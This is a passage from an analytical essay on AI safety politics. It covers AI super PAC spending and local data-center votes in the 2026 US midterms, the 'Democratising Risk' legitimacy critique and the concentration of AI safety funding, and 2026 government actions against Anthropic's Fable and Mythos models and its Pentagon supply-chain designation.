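| Guardrails Alliance, candidates it opposed | Lost: Gomez | Lost: Husted, Flint, Buckhout, Feely |
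| Tomorrow Together, candidates it opposed | None | Lost: Husted, Marshall, Ciscomani, Barrett, Van Orden, Bresnahan |

Gage puts total spending by AI-focused super PACs at $72.3 million, using a tracker of reports to the Federal Election Commission, with about $27.9 million from the industry side and $44.4 million from the safety and populist groups together. Stan gives a total of $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, using a tracker run by the writer Molly White. Rouhandeh (2026), in *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms*, counted just over $29 million in pro-AI spending a few days before the election, close to Gage's industry figure.

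The totals are fairly consistent, but all are well below the almost $200 million that Fortune reported in April, which probably included money the groups had raised but not spent on candidates. Counts for a single race can differ by half. For Darline Graham, the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina whom the industry supported most heavily, Gage reports $3.2 million in election filings and $4.8 million in press accounts.

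By Gage's figures, the groups that wanted regulation outspent the industry by about 60 percent, even though Leading the Future had raised more than $140 million, according to Curi. Leading the Future finished with just over $20 million in the bank, and direct spending on candidates doesn't include what its nonprofit arm spent on policy ads.

AI groups spent most of their election money on primaries. In *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, Sledge (2026) found from election filings that Leading the Future and Public First had spent $50.7 million on primaries. By late October, only 5 percent of AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races.

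The networks spent $21.3 million, about 42 percent of the primary money, on Bores. He was running for Congress in New York's 12th district, and Leading the Future had made him its first target. Weigel thought in November 2025 that the attack had helped Bores, who was then far behind the leading candidates. Bores finished second to Micah Lasher in June 2026, after Leading the Future had spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First had spent about $15 million for him.

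Both men were Democrats, so national party trends can't explain the result. But the race was a poor test of AI policy, because Lasher also campaigned on AI safety. The industry defeated a legislator it particularly disliked, but the winner did not clearly agree with it. Public First outspent the industry, but that was not enough to win.

Leading the Future then spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats. By October, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was saying AI money in politics was clearly not working. Curi reports that Brockman took back a $25 million donation to Leading the Future after pressure from tech workers. This is better evidence for the populist strategy than most of the election results, because it happened before the vote and bears directly on the goal of making industry money toxic, though it does not show that voters cared who funded a candidate.

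### The Democratic wave

Gage credits the two populist groups with eleven losses among eleven targets, but this counts Jon Husted, a Republican senator from Ohio, twice because he was on both lists. Nine of the ten actual targets were Republicans, and Democrats flipped more than 40 House seats that year. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow 2026) reports that Democrats also won control of Congress. Gage warns that the effect of the groups' money is therefore hard to separate from the effect of the Democratic wave.

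Party alone predicts nearly all the results in the table. It also predicts the losses of three Republicans outside the table whom another pro-AI group had supported: Susan Collins in Maine, Mike Rogers in Michigan and Ashley Hinson in Iowa. Of the 18 Republicans, including these three, only Pete Ricketts of Nebraska won.

Party was a poor guide to AI policy in the race for Florida's 25th district. The industry network backed the Democrat, Jared Moskowitz, while Public First backed his Republican opponent, Scott Singer. Moskowitz won, but this does not show that voters wanted lighter regulation, any more than the populists' record shows that voters wanted more.

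If each of the nine Republican targets had an 85 percent chance of losing without any ads about AI, and the races were independent, all nine would lose about 23 percent of the time (0.85<sup>9</sup> ≈ 0.23). In a wave election, the same national mood affects every race, which makes all nine losses even more likely. The groups also chose whom to oppose, and had good reason to pick Republicans who already looked beatable.

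Jimmy Gomez's defeat is harder to attribute to the wave. Gomez, a Democratic congressman from Los Angeles, lost to Angela Gonzales-Torres, a democratic socialist. Guardrails Alliance had announced $1.2 million in spending against Gomez and two Republicans. His loss fits the claim that industry support can hurt a candidate, but voters who wanted a more left-wing representative might have replaced him anyway.

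The same caution applies to the industry's failures. White (2026) reports in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* that most of the AI and cryptocurrency money in competitive races backed losers. According to Gage, Leading the Future entered three competitive general-election races and backed a Republican in each. Its support may have hurt them. For example, Annie Andrews, who beat Graham, called her "Data Center Darline." But Republicans were also losing many races in which nobody attacked them this way.

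A better test would compare how much vote share targeted Republicans lost since the previous election with the losses of similar Republicans whom nobody targeted. This would be more informative than a list of winners, because ads might lower a candidate's share by two points without changing who won. But the wave itself might be partly about AI, since Chow reports that anger over data centers helped Democrats. If so, comparing Republicans with one another would miss some of the issue's effect.

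Public First's candidates did about as well as one would expect from their parties, so its record is not evidence that its bipartisan approach failed. The defeated Republicans had not abandoned AI safety or quarreled with Democrats over how to describe it, so their defeat was not a split in the coalition. It still leaves fewer Republicans in Congress with a reason to support AI safety. Democrats may need those votes, because even with a majority they cannot pass a bill over Trump's veto without two-thirds of both houses.

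The populist groups made less effort to keep Republican allies. Rouhandeh counted $9 million spent by AI-skeptic groups on attacking Republicans by late October, and less than $1 million on attacking Democrats. Guardrails Alliance could say it opposed candidates of both parties, but Gomez lost to a democratic socialist, which did not help Republicans. Blavity quotes Shaunna Thomas, one of the group's leaders, on the need to stop an "autocratic takeover of the Trump administration and the tech sector."

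Thomas's remark names two opponents, and Republicans would react differently to each. Bannon and Hawley also complain about the tech sector, so talk of corporate power need not drive their followers away. But hardly any Trump supporters will join a campaign against a takeover by Trump. If Guardrails Alliance loses potential Republican allies, its attacks on the president are more likely to be the reason than its attacks on OpenAI. According to Gage, the populists want to make Democrats the party that stands up to the industry, which adds a partisan aim to their political framing.

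### The case for a corporate-power message

The most direct appeal to safety advocates from this side came from themayadecline (2026) in *I was Zohran's campaign manager*, published on November 14, eleven days after the election. She had run Zohran Mamdani's general-election campaign for mayor of New York and was now a senior adviser to Guardrails Alliance. She had also worked at GiveDirectly, a charity that sends cash to poor people, so she knew something about effective giving.

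She argues that the companies will fight any law strong enough to reduce the risk of extinction, because pausing frontier development or banning superintelligence would reduce their profits. She concludes that AI safety is fundamentally a campaign against corporate power, like those labor and the populist left have fought before, and that it should use their message and tactics. She applies this to Anthropic as much as to OpenAI. She thinks Anthropic's reputation as the responsible company may be a branding exercise, and that its main incentive is profit, since it has sold shares to the public.

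She also expects the struggle to last for decades, because technology will keep advancing after the first law passes. Restrictions on using AI to deny people health benefits or replace workers, or on putting chatbots in schools, would reduce the companies' profits too, so people who care about any of these harms share an opponent with people who fear extinction. She thinks these harms also weaken society's ability to withstand a catastrophe.

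The premise about profits is persuasive for a pause, but less so for safety testing or incident reports, which might even suit the largest companies. Groups with a common opponent may also have different demands. A ban on classroom chatbots would hardly affect a company that earns most of its money from programmers, and would not stop anyone from training a more dangerous model. Labor groups and safety advocates could win several such laws together and still disagree about superintelligence.

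One can also accept her account of who will oppose regulation without adopting her message. Even if every AI company fights a safety bill, its supporters can defend it as protection against cyberattacks or rogue systems. They need to know their opponents' motives to plan a campaign, but voters may care more about what the law would prevent.

Others have argued for a broad movement without focusing only on corporate power. Transformer suggests that protests over conditional demands, such as asking executives to pause if all their rivals do, can attract only a limited number of people, and that a technical community raised the alarm before building a popular coalition. *Can we use the populist sentiment as a force for good?* argues that change comes from movements and that a broad one has to accept ideological discomfort. It cites the Civil Rights Act as a law that a conservative president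 passed because of a movement. Lyndon Johnson was a liberal Democrat, but the example works better for Congress, where a larger share of Republicans than Democrats voted for the act in 1964. An openly political movement won votes in both parties, though the parties then divided over civil rights for decades.

Safety advocates who want Republican support worry about a similar division. *AI Safety Can’t Afford a Second Cause* calls bipartisanship "an unstable equilibrium" that hostile people will try to upset. It argues for a frame that gives each side its own reason to care, which a campaign built on left-wing traditions would struggle to provide. A reader commenting at Transformer says more bluntly that a purely left-wing movement will not persuade a right-wing administration. The reader thinks right-wing populists could come to fear both extinction and permanent dependence on government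 payments if advocates described these in the right's own language and kept them separate from other left-wing causes.

*The current AI strategic landscape* expresses a fear that a left-right split would be disastrous and is almost inevitable. This fear carries some weight because the writer is a veteran of campaigns for economic equality and lower emissions and shares most of the populists' politics. The essay suggests ways to interest conservatives in AI safety, but the writer does not want to pretend to be one, so people with real conservative convictions would have to deliver much of that message.

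A commenter on *In my experience, the vast majority of people in AI safety* worries about conflationary alliances, in which people unite behind the same words but mean different things by them. The commenter thinks such alliances have already backfired somewhat with the Trump administration, but reports that most people in the field favor using other concerns about AI to build support for shared policies. The worry is more about vagueness than political language, since "AI safety" can be as ambiguous as "hold AI companies accountable." A union that wants severance pay and a researcher who wants a limit on training runs could both call for accountability, and each could feel cheated by the resulting bill.

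None of these critics cites a Republican vote or ally that the cause lost in 2026 because of the populist groups. That is not surprising so soon after an election in which the groups mostly tried to defeat Republicans. Democrats may now write a bill in the populists' language. If they do, how Republicans who opposed the 2025 moratorium vote on it would be much better evidence of whether the groups alienated them than election results in a wave year.

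### The data center votes

Local votes on data centers came closer to a direct test of a left-right coalition. Voters decided against the industry in 40 of 41 measures across ten states. Almost 20 of the measures were in Ohio, which Gearino (2026), in *How Data Center Opponents Won the Election*, calls the epicenter of the movement. Teale (2026), in *Voters reject data centers in local ballot initiatives*, likewise found one industry win, in Harwood, North Dakota, among more than 40 votes.

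*A generative election* (Merchant, 2026) quotes a report that Edgewater, Florida, wrote a ban into its city charter, while Perry, Ohio, put financial and operational limits on large developers seeking tax breaks. Other votes were only advisory. *Voters overwhelmingly reject data centers in local referenda* (Miller, 2026) reports that almost 80 percent of voters in Joliet, Illinois, told the city council not to approve data centers. It also reports that voters in four townships in southwestern Illinois opposed future data centers by at least 74 percent, and by 83 percent in Chouteau Township.

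Margins like these are hard to produce without support from both parties. If, for example, half of the voters in Chouteau were Republicans, about two-thirds of those Republicans would have had to oppose data centers even if every other voter did, because (83 − 50) ÷ 50 is 0.66. The higher the Republican share of voters, the more Republicans must have opposed them. This calculation does not depend on how the national wave affected candidates, though a wave can bring more Democrats to the polls.

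Voters opposed data centers for different reasons. Betz (2026), in *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*, lists electricity costs, land use and local control. Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, adds pollution, and notes that Black environmental organizers had been fighting the issue for years. Gage says that left-wing populists and Trump's populist supporters both opposed the tech industry on data centers. As in the moratorium fight, they could oppose the same thing for different reasons.

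The votes show that an openly political fight can unite left and right, but they don't show that a message about corporate power united them. Ballot questions are about a building and usually don't name a party. A voter could reject a data center to protect a view or a water supply while admiring the company that planned it. Researchers would have to test different campaign messages in similar towns to find out whether talk of corporate power added votes to those already won by concern about electricity prices.

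Large majorities voted against data centers despite partisan advertising. Winsor (2026), in *‘Smart Republicans Are Terrified’*, wrote in September that neither party had claimed the backlash against big technology companies as its own, though Democrats had partly done so on data centers. Merchant cites a count of more than 130 federal and gubernatorial races in which Democrats ran ads against data centers or the tech industry. Many Republicans evidently voted against data centers anyway, as Lovely's argument about popular causes would predict. They may have been responding to a local project without connecting it to the national party's ads.

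It is doubtful that this support can carry over to extinction risk. An earlier edition of *The AI Factions* describes the campaign to stop data centers as the left-wing populists' main source of popular power. It says they hope the campaign will make broader AI regulation possible, but some of them think it is the wrong fight to attach to AI regulation. A company blocked in one town can look for another. Local bans would slow frontier development only if enough places adopted them to limit total computing power, which most voters were probably not trying to do.

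Members of Congress are further apart on data centers than these local majorities suggest. Rouhandeh reports that Newsweek scored their positions from 1 for skeptics to 5 for boosters, with Republicans averaging 3.64 and Democrats 1.97. Scores on AI as a whole were largely mixed across party lines. On data centers, Republican legislators are therefore defending an industry project that many of their own voters have just rejected. Some may change sides to match those voters. A campaign against corporate power could encourage them to do so, though targeting their president would make it harder.

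## Who sets the priorities and who pays for them

The legitimacy objection is that hardly anyone outside existential-risk research has had a say in which dangers it studies or what it recommends, although its subject is everyone's survival. Cremer and Kemp's *Democratising Risk* makes the most detailed case for this objection. When they wrote the paper, Kemp worked at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and Cremer at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, whose director, Bostrom, was one of the paper's main targets. In *How effective altruists ignored risk*, Cremer (2023) recalls that they thought much of the field's methodology "made no sense" and hoped criticism would make room for other approaches.

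### The argument of *Democratising Risk*

Cremer and Kemp criticize what they call the techno-utopian approach, a combination of three beliefs. Transhumanists see value in using technology to move beyond present human nature. Total utilitarians want as much well-being as possible in the universe, whoever has it. Strong longtermists think that, at least in some situations, we should do whatever has the best expected effect on the distant future. An author can belong to the approach without holding all three beliefs. The argument runs roughly as follows:

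1. The field's best-known definitions measure an existential catastrophe by the future value it destroys, so nobody can apply them without deciding which futures are valuable.
2. In practice, researchers make that decision in a techno-utopian way.
3. Few people share techno-utopian values.
4. Those values influence which risks researchers rank highest and which remedies they recommend.
5. So people who hold these values should not make such choices for everyone else.

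The best evidence for premise 2 is Bostrom's 2013 definition, which counts a permanent failure to reach "technological maturity" as an existential catastrophe. Technological maturity is roughly the highest achievable level of economic productivity and control over nature. Under this definition, if people lived sustainably and equitably for a billion years without much new technology, that would be an existential catastrophe, just as extinction in a nuclear war would be.

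Ord's *The Precipice* speaks more neutrally of humanity's "long-term potential". Ord would leave the question of what that potential is to a "Long Reflection", held once the risks are low. Cremer and Kemp answer that we can't tell which risks threaten our potential until we know what it is. *Existential risk assessment*, a reply from within the field to the risk researcher Seth Baum, notes a related problem, that the term "existential catastrophe" can be a value judgment or a plain description.

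The evidence for premise 3 is weaker. Cremer and Kemp cite a survey in which 23.6 percent of philosophers favored consequentialism, the family of theories that includes utilitarianism. But deontology, the most popular theory, had only slightly more support, so a field built on any single moral theory would be unrepresentative. They also cite a 2007 survey of 760 members of the World Transhumanist Association, which found that 90 percent were men, but this describes that association rather than existential-risk researchers. They acknowledge that nobody has properly surveyed what the world's population wants from the distant future, and that an unpopular view may still be correct.

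For premise 4, Cremer and Kemp point out that Ord considers AI the greatest existential risk of the next hundred years but recommends research on aligned AI instead of delaying or stopping its development. Existential-risk researchers are more willing to restrict dangerous experiments on viruses. Cremer and Kemp suspect this is because a techno-utopian future needs advanced AI but not those experiments. But a ban on the experiments may have looked more achievable because nobody makes billions of dollars from them.

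Their complaint also fits the field less well than it did in 2021. They list the Future of Life Institute among the organizations built with technology fortunes, with $10 million from Elon Musk and later $25 million from the cryptocurrency billionaire Vitalik Buterin for an AI safety program. But the institute also published the 2023 letter asking for a pause.

Cremer and Kemp also fear that governments will use talk of extinction to justify emergency powers, as the United States used the nuclear threat to justify secrecy and to let one person order a nuclear attack. They cite Bostrom's paper on the "vulnerable world hypothesis", which discusses constant worldwide surveillance as protection against technologies that would otherwise destroy civilization. Several readers objected that Bostrom was describing what would be necessary if the hypothesis were true, and that he discussed the dangers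 of surveillance at length. Cremer replied that what matters is how people read the paper, which a policy journal published with a box of policy implications. The readers are right about what Bostrom argued, but a government that wanted more surveillance could easily cite the paper without his conditions.

Cremer and Kemp's paper proposes separating the study of how catastrophes happen from the ethics of what would be lost. Researchers would state their moral assumptions and recruit colleagues with different values. They would also study what makes societies vulnerable, as disaster researchers do, instead of looking only for hazards that could kill everyone. Most ambitiously, the paper calls for deliberative assemblies of ordinary citizens to approve policy recommendations before governments act on them.

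### How the field received the paper

Cremer and Kemp announced the paper on the Effective Altruism Forum in December 2021 and called it the most emotionally draining one they had ever written. More than 20 people had reviewed it, about half of them chosen because they were likely to be skeptical, and Cremer and Kemp released the 28th version. Many reviewers disagreed respectfully and improved the paper. Others accused Cremer and Kemp of bad intentions, and some tried to stop publication, largely because they feared offending funders.

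Cremer and Kemp said they had lost friends, collaborators and mentors in disagreements over whether to publish and whether EA funders would then reject them and their institutions. Senior scholars had told them privately that any critique of central EA figures would make it impossible to get EA funding. Cremer and Kemp did not know whether this was true.

Scholars feared that funders would retaliate over critical papers, but several funders promptly denied it. MacAskill offered to help pay for more criticism, and another grantmaker promised not to hold such papers against anyone. A commenter at Open Philanthropy said that whoever had predicted retaliation did not speak for the organization. Cremer added that her experience with people there suggested the opposite of what the scholars feared.

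One reader found it hard to believe that established researchers had discouraged publication over concerns about funding, but was convinced after speaking privately with Cremer. The same reader thought the pressure came from particular circumstances and did not exist throughout EA. Another reader had heard similar warnings from several people. By contrast, a researcher at an organization funded by Open Philanthropy had published several critiques of other Open Philanthropy grantees, and had found that disagreeing with the funder didn't matter much if the arguments were good.

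Kemp had written an early draft of the paper with Émile Torres, a prominent critic of longtermism, and some readers thought the announcement should have said so. Cremer answered that she and Kemp had stopped working with Torres because they wanted to change the content and tone, and that the reviewers she complained about had seen a completely different paper.

Critics of the paper itself mostly said that it covered too much and made too many claims without arguing for them. One critic asked why it never mentioned how hard it would be to include future generations in a democratic process. The question is fair, because a vote among the living excludes nearly everyone longtermists worry about. But future people haven't authorized longtermists to speak for them either.

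The episode is good evidence that some senior researchers expected funders to punish criticism, but not that any funder did so. The expectation alone can do harm. A junior researcher who thinks a paper has a 10 percent chance of losing her the grant that pays her salary may sensibly drop it, even if the real chance is zero. Public reassurance helps, but funders reject most applications without a full explanation, so if they rejected hers, she could not be sure why.

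A single case also can't show how common such fears are. When a researcher later asked for other examples, another critique's anonymous writers replied that there would be few, because a chilling effect keeps people from publishing. That is a reasonable answer, but it means that counting published critiques can't show how common the fears are either. Researchers could be surveyed anonymously about whether they had ever abandoned a paper for fear of a funder.

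Cremer and Kemp's observation that reviewers who identified with EA reacted worst is weak evidence of bias, since those reviewers were also the most likely to disagree. Any exclusion from the field was also temporary, since Cremer and Kemp published the paper in 2024 as a chapter of *An Anthology of Global Risk*, which has two other chapters on democracy and existential risk.

### Why the standard replies miss the objection

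Someone who defends a division of labor assumes that the specialists want the same thing. An alignment researcher and a campaigner can divide the work of preventing extinction, but not the decision on whether humanity should eventually build superintelligence, because the researcher may be trying to make it safe while the campaigner is trying to make sure nobody ever builds it.

Neglectedness has a similar limitation. Effective altruists multiply it by importance, which they can't estimate until somebody decides what counts as good. Cremer and Kemp quote a low estimate of 10<sup>16</sup> future people if humanity stays on Earth. Someone who counts them all equally will consider preventing extinction about 1.25 million times as important as someone who counts only the 8 billion people alive today would. That difference outweighs any difference in how many people work on each problem.

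Nonpartisanship concerns political parties, so a research center can be nonpartisan and still unrepresentative of humanity. For example, it could employ equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans who all went to the same few universities and all wanted to colonize space.

### The best direct defenses

The most persuasive defense is that people with almost any moral view want to prevent extinction. Cremer and Kemp largely agree, saying that most people would presumably want to avoid extinction and that very different theories of value give reasons to care about it. The objection is therefore much weaker against research on extinction than against research on "lost potential".

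The case for preventing extinction also doesn't depend on counting trillions of future people. Lowering the risk by one in a million would save 8,000 of today's 8 billion people in expectation. At the $5,000 per life that Chappell cites for GiveWell's top charities, saving 8,000 people with bed nets would cost $40 million. Funders gave roughly $570 million to AI safety in 2025. Counting only people now alive, that money would match bed nets in expected lives saved per dollar if it lowered the risk by about 14 in a million. Nobody knows whether it did, but that is a factual question that people with different values, such as a transhumanist and a Catholic bishop, could work on together.

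People who all want to survive might still disagree about how to lower existential risk. A long pause in AI development could delay new medicines, and strict surveillance could prevent some attacks with engineered viruses while greatly reducing freedom. A shared wish to survive isn't enough to decide how much delay or loss of freedom to accept.

Defenders also say that experts set the agenda in every science, as when physicists rather than voters decide which particles to look for. A commenter on the paper gave the example of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), whose authors are also disproportionately highly educated Western men, and asked whether citizens with no training in climate science should replace them. Another commenter answered that the IPCC, unlike the existential-risk field, works by consensus and represents countries around the world. Governments approve its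 summaries for policymakers line by line.

Kemp's position on climate is consistent with the paper. In *Reply to Bhowmik et al*, Kemp, Xu and colleagues say that assessments of catastrophic climate risk should also feed into open democratic deliberation. Experts would still estimate the risks, and citizens would help decide how to respond. Existential-risk researchers can accept that division, and most already leave the final decision on laws to legislatures. But legislatures can choose only among the proposals they are given, and companies decide to train new models without asking any legislature.

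freedomandutility (2021), in *Technocracy vs populism*, wrote in response to the paper that effective altruists were advocating more technocratic decisions without having formally thought about it. The post asks how much weight policymakers should give to public opinion when it differs greatly from expert opinion. Somebody replied that there is often no stable public opinion to weigh, because a change of wording can reverse a poll, and that experts who influence policy mostly displace other experts rather than the public. The first point is a good reason to prefer deliberation to polls. The second, if true, makes the field's influence less undemocratic than it sounds, but not more representative.

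Cremer and Kemp also argue that diverse groups make better judgments, citing the economists Lu Hong and Scott Page. In Hong and Page's model, a varied group of problem solvers can outperform a group of the best individual solvers. But the model assumes that everyone agrees on which solutions are better and differs only in how they search for them. It therefore supports recruiting historians and disaster researchers to estimate risks, but it doesn't address disagreements about which future to pursue.

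The third defense, that anyone can judge research apart from who paid for it, is true of a single result. If a funder pays for a test that detects deception in a model, a skeptic can run the test again. But readers can't check studies that nobody funded. Suppose a foundation pays for ten sound papers on making superintelligence safe and none on how countries might agree not to build it. A legislator who read all ten might conclude that making superintelligence safe was the only serious approach.

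### Where the money comes from

Cremer and Kemp found that by December 2021 Open Philanthropy had given $196 million to work on AI risks (not all of them existential), $99 million to biosecurity and $37 million to other global catastrophic risks. The Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, provided most of that money.

AI safety funding remains concentrated. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, accounts for about 72 percent of the 2025 total in Manifund's list of funders and 54 percent of the total expected for 2026. Its real share may be higher because the totals count some grants twice.

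Wenar (2024) writes that philosophers "captured some big-bet billionaires, who in turn captured the philosophers". It is hard to say who influenced whom, because a donor may support a philosopher's ideas after being persuaded by them. The danger of relying on a few donors is easier to demonstrate. When Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, collapsed in November 2022, the fund he had set up for longtermist projects collapsed too, and grantees lost money they had been counting on.

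AI companies and their employees are becoming a larger source of funds. In *The funding conversation we left unfinished*, jenn (2025) wrote that many people in the industry were familiar with EA, were making huge amounts of money and intended to donate, and that Anthropic was expected to let its employees sell shares. Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to give away 80 percent of their wealth. AI companies also fund safety research directly by employing researchers and giving grants to outsiders.

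These donors would make the field less dependent on Moskovitz and Tuna, but more dependent on the industry whose products it studies. Suppose an Anthropic employee has $10 million in shares and plans to donate half. If a pause on frontier training cut the share price by 40 percent, the donation would fall from $5 million to $3 million. The employee may support a pause anyway, but a group that campaigns for one is asking its donors to back a policy that could reduce both their wealth and their donations. Comparing how often donors with and without AI company shares fund such campaigns would help show whether this matters.

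Crary (2024) goes further and charges that longtermists' funders "are rushing to build artificial general intelligence" while calling it a great danger. Musk fits this description. He signed the 2023 letter asking for a pause and launched an AI company that same year. Jaan Tallinn, who helped found Kemp's center in Cambridge, is a harder case. He led Anthropic's first large investment round in 2021, but he also signed the letter and helped found the institute that wrote it. Moskovitz also invested in Anthropic. A donor might invest to make money or to gain influence over a company that others would have funded anyway, and outsiders can't easily tell which.

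In her post announcing the paper, Cremer responded to this concentration by calling for breaking up large EA funders, protecting whistleblowers and giving the wider community a say in how funders distribute money. She separately proposed, in a passage quoted in *The EA community does not own its donors’ money*, that EA make its funding decisions collectively within five years, starting with experiments on small sums.

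One objection in the post that quotes this proposal is that Moskovitz and Tuna's money belongs to them. Another is that it is unclear who the "community" is, since someone might qualify by reading certain books, attending conferences or working for an EA organization. A commenter on the post argued that people who accept lower pay to do EA work also contribute, so they have some claim on how the money is spent.

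The post is right that only the donors can decide to give up control. But their legal right to spend the money does not entitle them to decide what humanity should risk. Collective control by effective altruists would not solve that problem either, because several thousand people who attend the same conferences hardly represent humanity any better than two donors do.

### Looking like a bid for power

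Even someone who thinks the field has a right to set its own priorities should care how this looks to others. In *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies*, written while he worked at OpenAI, Ngo (2024) calls the AI safety community "structurally power-seeking", meaning that it tends to act in ways that greatly increase its power, such as raising money, gaining influence in governments and companies, hiring people who share its concerns and trying to control which values AI systems have. He doesn't claim its members are selfish, and he thinks getting anything done requires seeking some power.

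Ngo thinks AI safety does more to gather power than most advocacy movements because its members focus on results, feel great urgency and recruit mainly from an elite. But people distrust anyone who seems to be gathering power, whatever the stated reason, because self-interested people also give good reasons. As examples of this distrust, he cites attacks on billionaire philanthropy, complaints from AI ethics researchers about whose values AI will have, and the movement for open-source AI. As AI becomes more important, he expects people who are better at winning power struggles to get involved.

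He advises putting more effort into informing the public and preventing any group from gaining too much power. He would worry less about whether decision-makers already fear AI and more about whether they are competent. Above all, he wants people to stop thinking it is their job to "ensure" that AI goes well, because that belief leads them to control others, which provokes resistance and makes them want still more control.

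Later events fit part of this argument. The industry's political network attacked Alex Bores as a front for effective altruism, and Anthropic's backing for Public First made it easy to describe a campaign for safety rules as one company's bid for influence. But the industry had good reason to oppose Bores no matter how modestly safety advocates behaved. One reader who later reviewed Ngo's post thought it had underestimated how hard it is to avoid polarization once many voters care about AI, at least without American electoral reform.

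Ngo's advice also leaves it unclear how outsiders could tell that the field had changed. Sincere and self-interested groups both publish reports and talk about the public good. An outsider would learn more from seeing a group give up some control, for example by letting people with no connection to EA choose some of its grants.

### Asking the public

The assemblies Cremer and Kemp propose have precedents in climate policy. In 2020, 108 randomly selected British residents heard from experts over several weekends and recommended how the country should reach net zero emissions. A commenter on *Democratising Risk* thought the results were fairly sensible. Another doubted that a global assembly would spend much on AI, engineered viruses or nuclear war. Neither could point to an assembly that had tried to divide money among existential risks.

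AI companies have begun to consult the public on narrower matters. In August 2025 OpenAI reported that it had asked more than 1,000 people around the world how its models should behave, compared their views with its own rules, and changed some of the rules. That year Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab also worked with several companies, including Meta, on a forum where members of the public would discuss AI agents. Companies can use these efforts to learn how people want their products to behave, but the legitimacy objection also concerns the decision to keep building those products, which the consultations take as given.

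An assembly on extinction risk would be harder to run than one on how chatbots should behave. The organizers would have to choose experts to brief the members, and AI experts disagree about whether the danger is large or negligible. If safety organizations chose the experts, critics could fairly say that the same small group was still setting the agenda. Opposing sides could instead each choose half the experts and agree on the questions in advance. A funder could try this with a few million dollars of grants, but would have to promise to fund whatever the members chose.

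## Technical safety work and political decisions in 2026

The US government and the AI companies made the most important decisions about frontier models in 2026 without input from any citizens' assembly, and sometimes within hours. Four of these decisions test the dependence objection, which holds that technical results reduce risk only if political decisions put them to use. In each case, one party already had a technical finding or a safeguard, and that party or another decided how much weight to give it.

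### The withdrawal of two Anthropic models

On June 9 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5. The Brennan Center (2026) describes it as the public version of Claude Mythos 5, a more advanced model for cybersecurity work. Anthropic explained in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that Fable's safeguards passed some requests to a weaker model.

Three days later the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using either model. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* that the company shut both off for everyone late that Friday. The department relied on export controls, which restrict the transfer of sensitive goods and technology to foreigners. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, calls this an escalation and advises developers to consider whether they need ways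 to check their users' nationality. Anthropic may have cut off everyone because a company without such checks has no other way to obey an order about foreigners.

Anthropic did not deny that the government should be able to block a release. EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026) quotes its statement that such a power belongs in a statutory process "grounded in technical facts." The order followed concerns about the models' security capabilities, so technical facts played some part in it, though evidently too small a part in Anthropic's view.

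Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick withdrew the controls on June 30. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes him as citing an evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the two models. In export law, diversion means a product reaches someone other than its approved user. The evaluation would therefore have covered who could obtain the models, which is only one part of their safety.

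Access returned on July 1. RANE's *Anthropic to Restore Access to Fable 5 AI Model* (2026) reports that Fable would fall back to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, for some routine tasks, including coding and debugging. If officials had asked for this change, a technical safeguard helped end the dispute. But outsiders can't tell whether the safeguard, Anthropic's controls on access, or something else persuaded officials.

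Some observers doubt that the models were the real issue. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the result an "arbitrary, post-hoc system", and a writer there suspects that officials were not seriously alarmed and were continuing a feud with Anthropic. The feud cannot explain everything, because the government soon pressured OpenAI too. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that on June 26 OpenAI confirmed it would first release GPT-5.6 only to a limited number of government-vetted organizations. OpenAI complied but said the arrangement should not become the long-term default.

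This happened under an executive order Trump had signed earlier in June, which provided for a "voluntary framework" for reviewing frontier models. Just Security noted that the order disclaimed mandatory licensing, and argued that the administration could not lawfully have imposed it without statutory authority. Just Security expected the courts to block any attempt. The administration instead relied on export law and on companies' wish to stay on good terms with it.

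Critics on the right and the left reached much the same conclusion about the order. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) calls it a preapproval regime in practice, and the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the framework voluntary "in name only". The administration reportedly finalized the framework in early August but did not publish it. In October, Conner wrote in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) that it was still unclear which models the framework covered, who had access to it, and whether companies could also share their models with foreign governments. Axios's *AI+ Government* uses the phrase "shadow AI policy" for intervening in one company at a time this way.

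Because of this secrecy, a technical researcher who wanted to design a test that would satisfy the government could not look up what the government wanted to know. The dependence objection usually concerns officials who ignore good technical work, but here officials may have used technical work in ways that nobody outside the government could see.

### The Pentagon dispute

Anthropic's older dispute with the administration was about who should control a model after the military has bought access to it. Anthropic set limits on using Claude for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers that might endanger the systems they supply.

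On September 25 a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold Anthropic's designation as a supply chain risk. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (2026) explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. In August a federal court in California had ruled that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. In October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, but the September ruling still stood in mid-November.

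The safeguard was Anthropic's control over what its models would do, and better alignment research would have increased that control. Christiano would leave the contested choices to others, but the contested choice here was whether the developer should have that control at all. A more reliable way to make Claude refuse to help with surveillance would have strengthened the government's case by giving the company more influence over a military tool.

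If a different technical result had let the Pentagon verify that Anthropic could not alter a model after delivery, the government would have had less reason to fear interference. But Anthropic would then have been unable to enforce its limits. Engineers can build for either outcome once somebody has decided between them.

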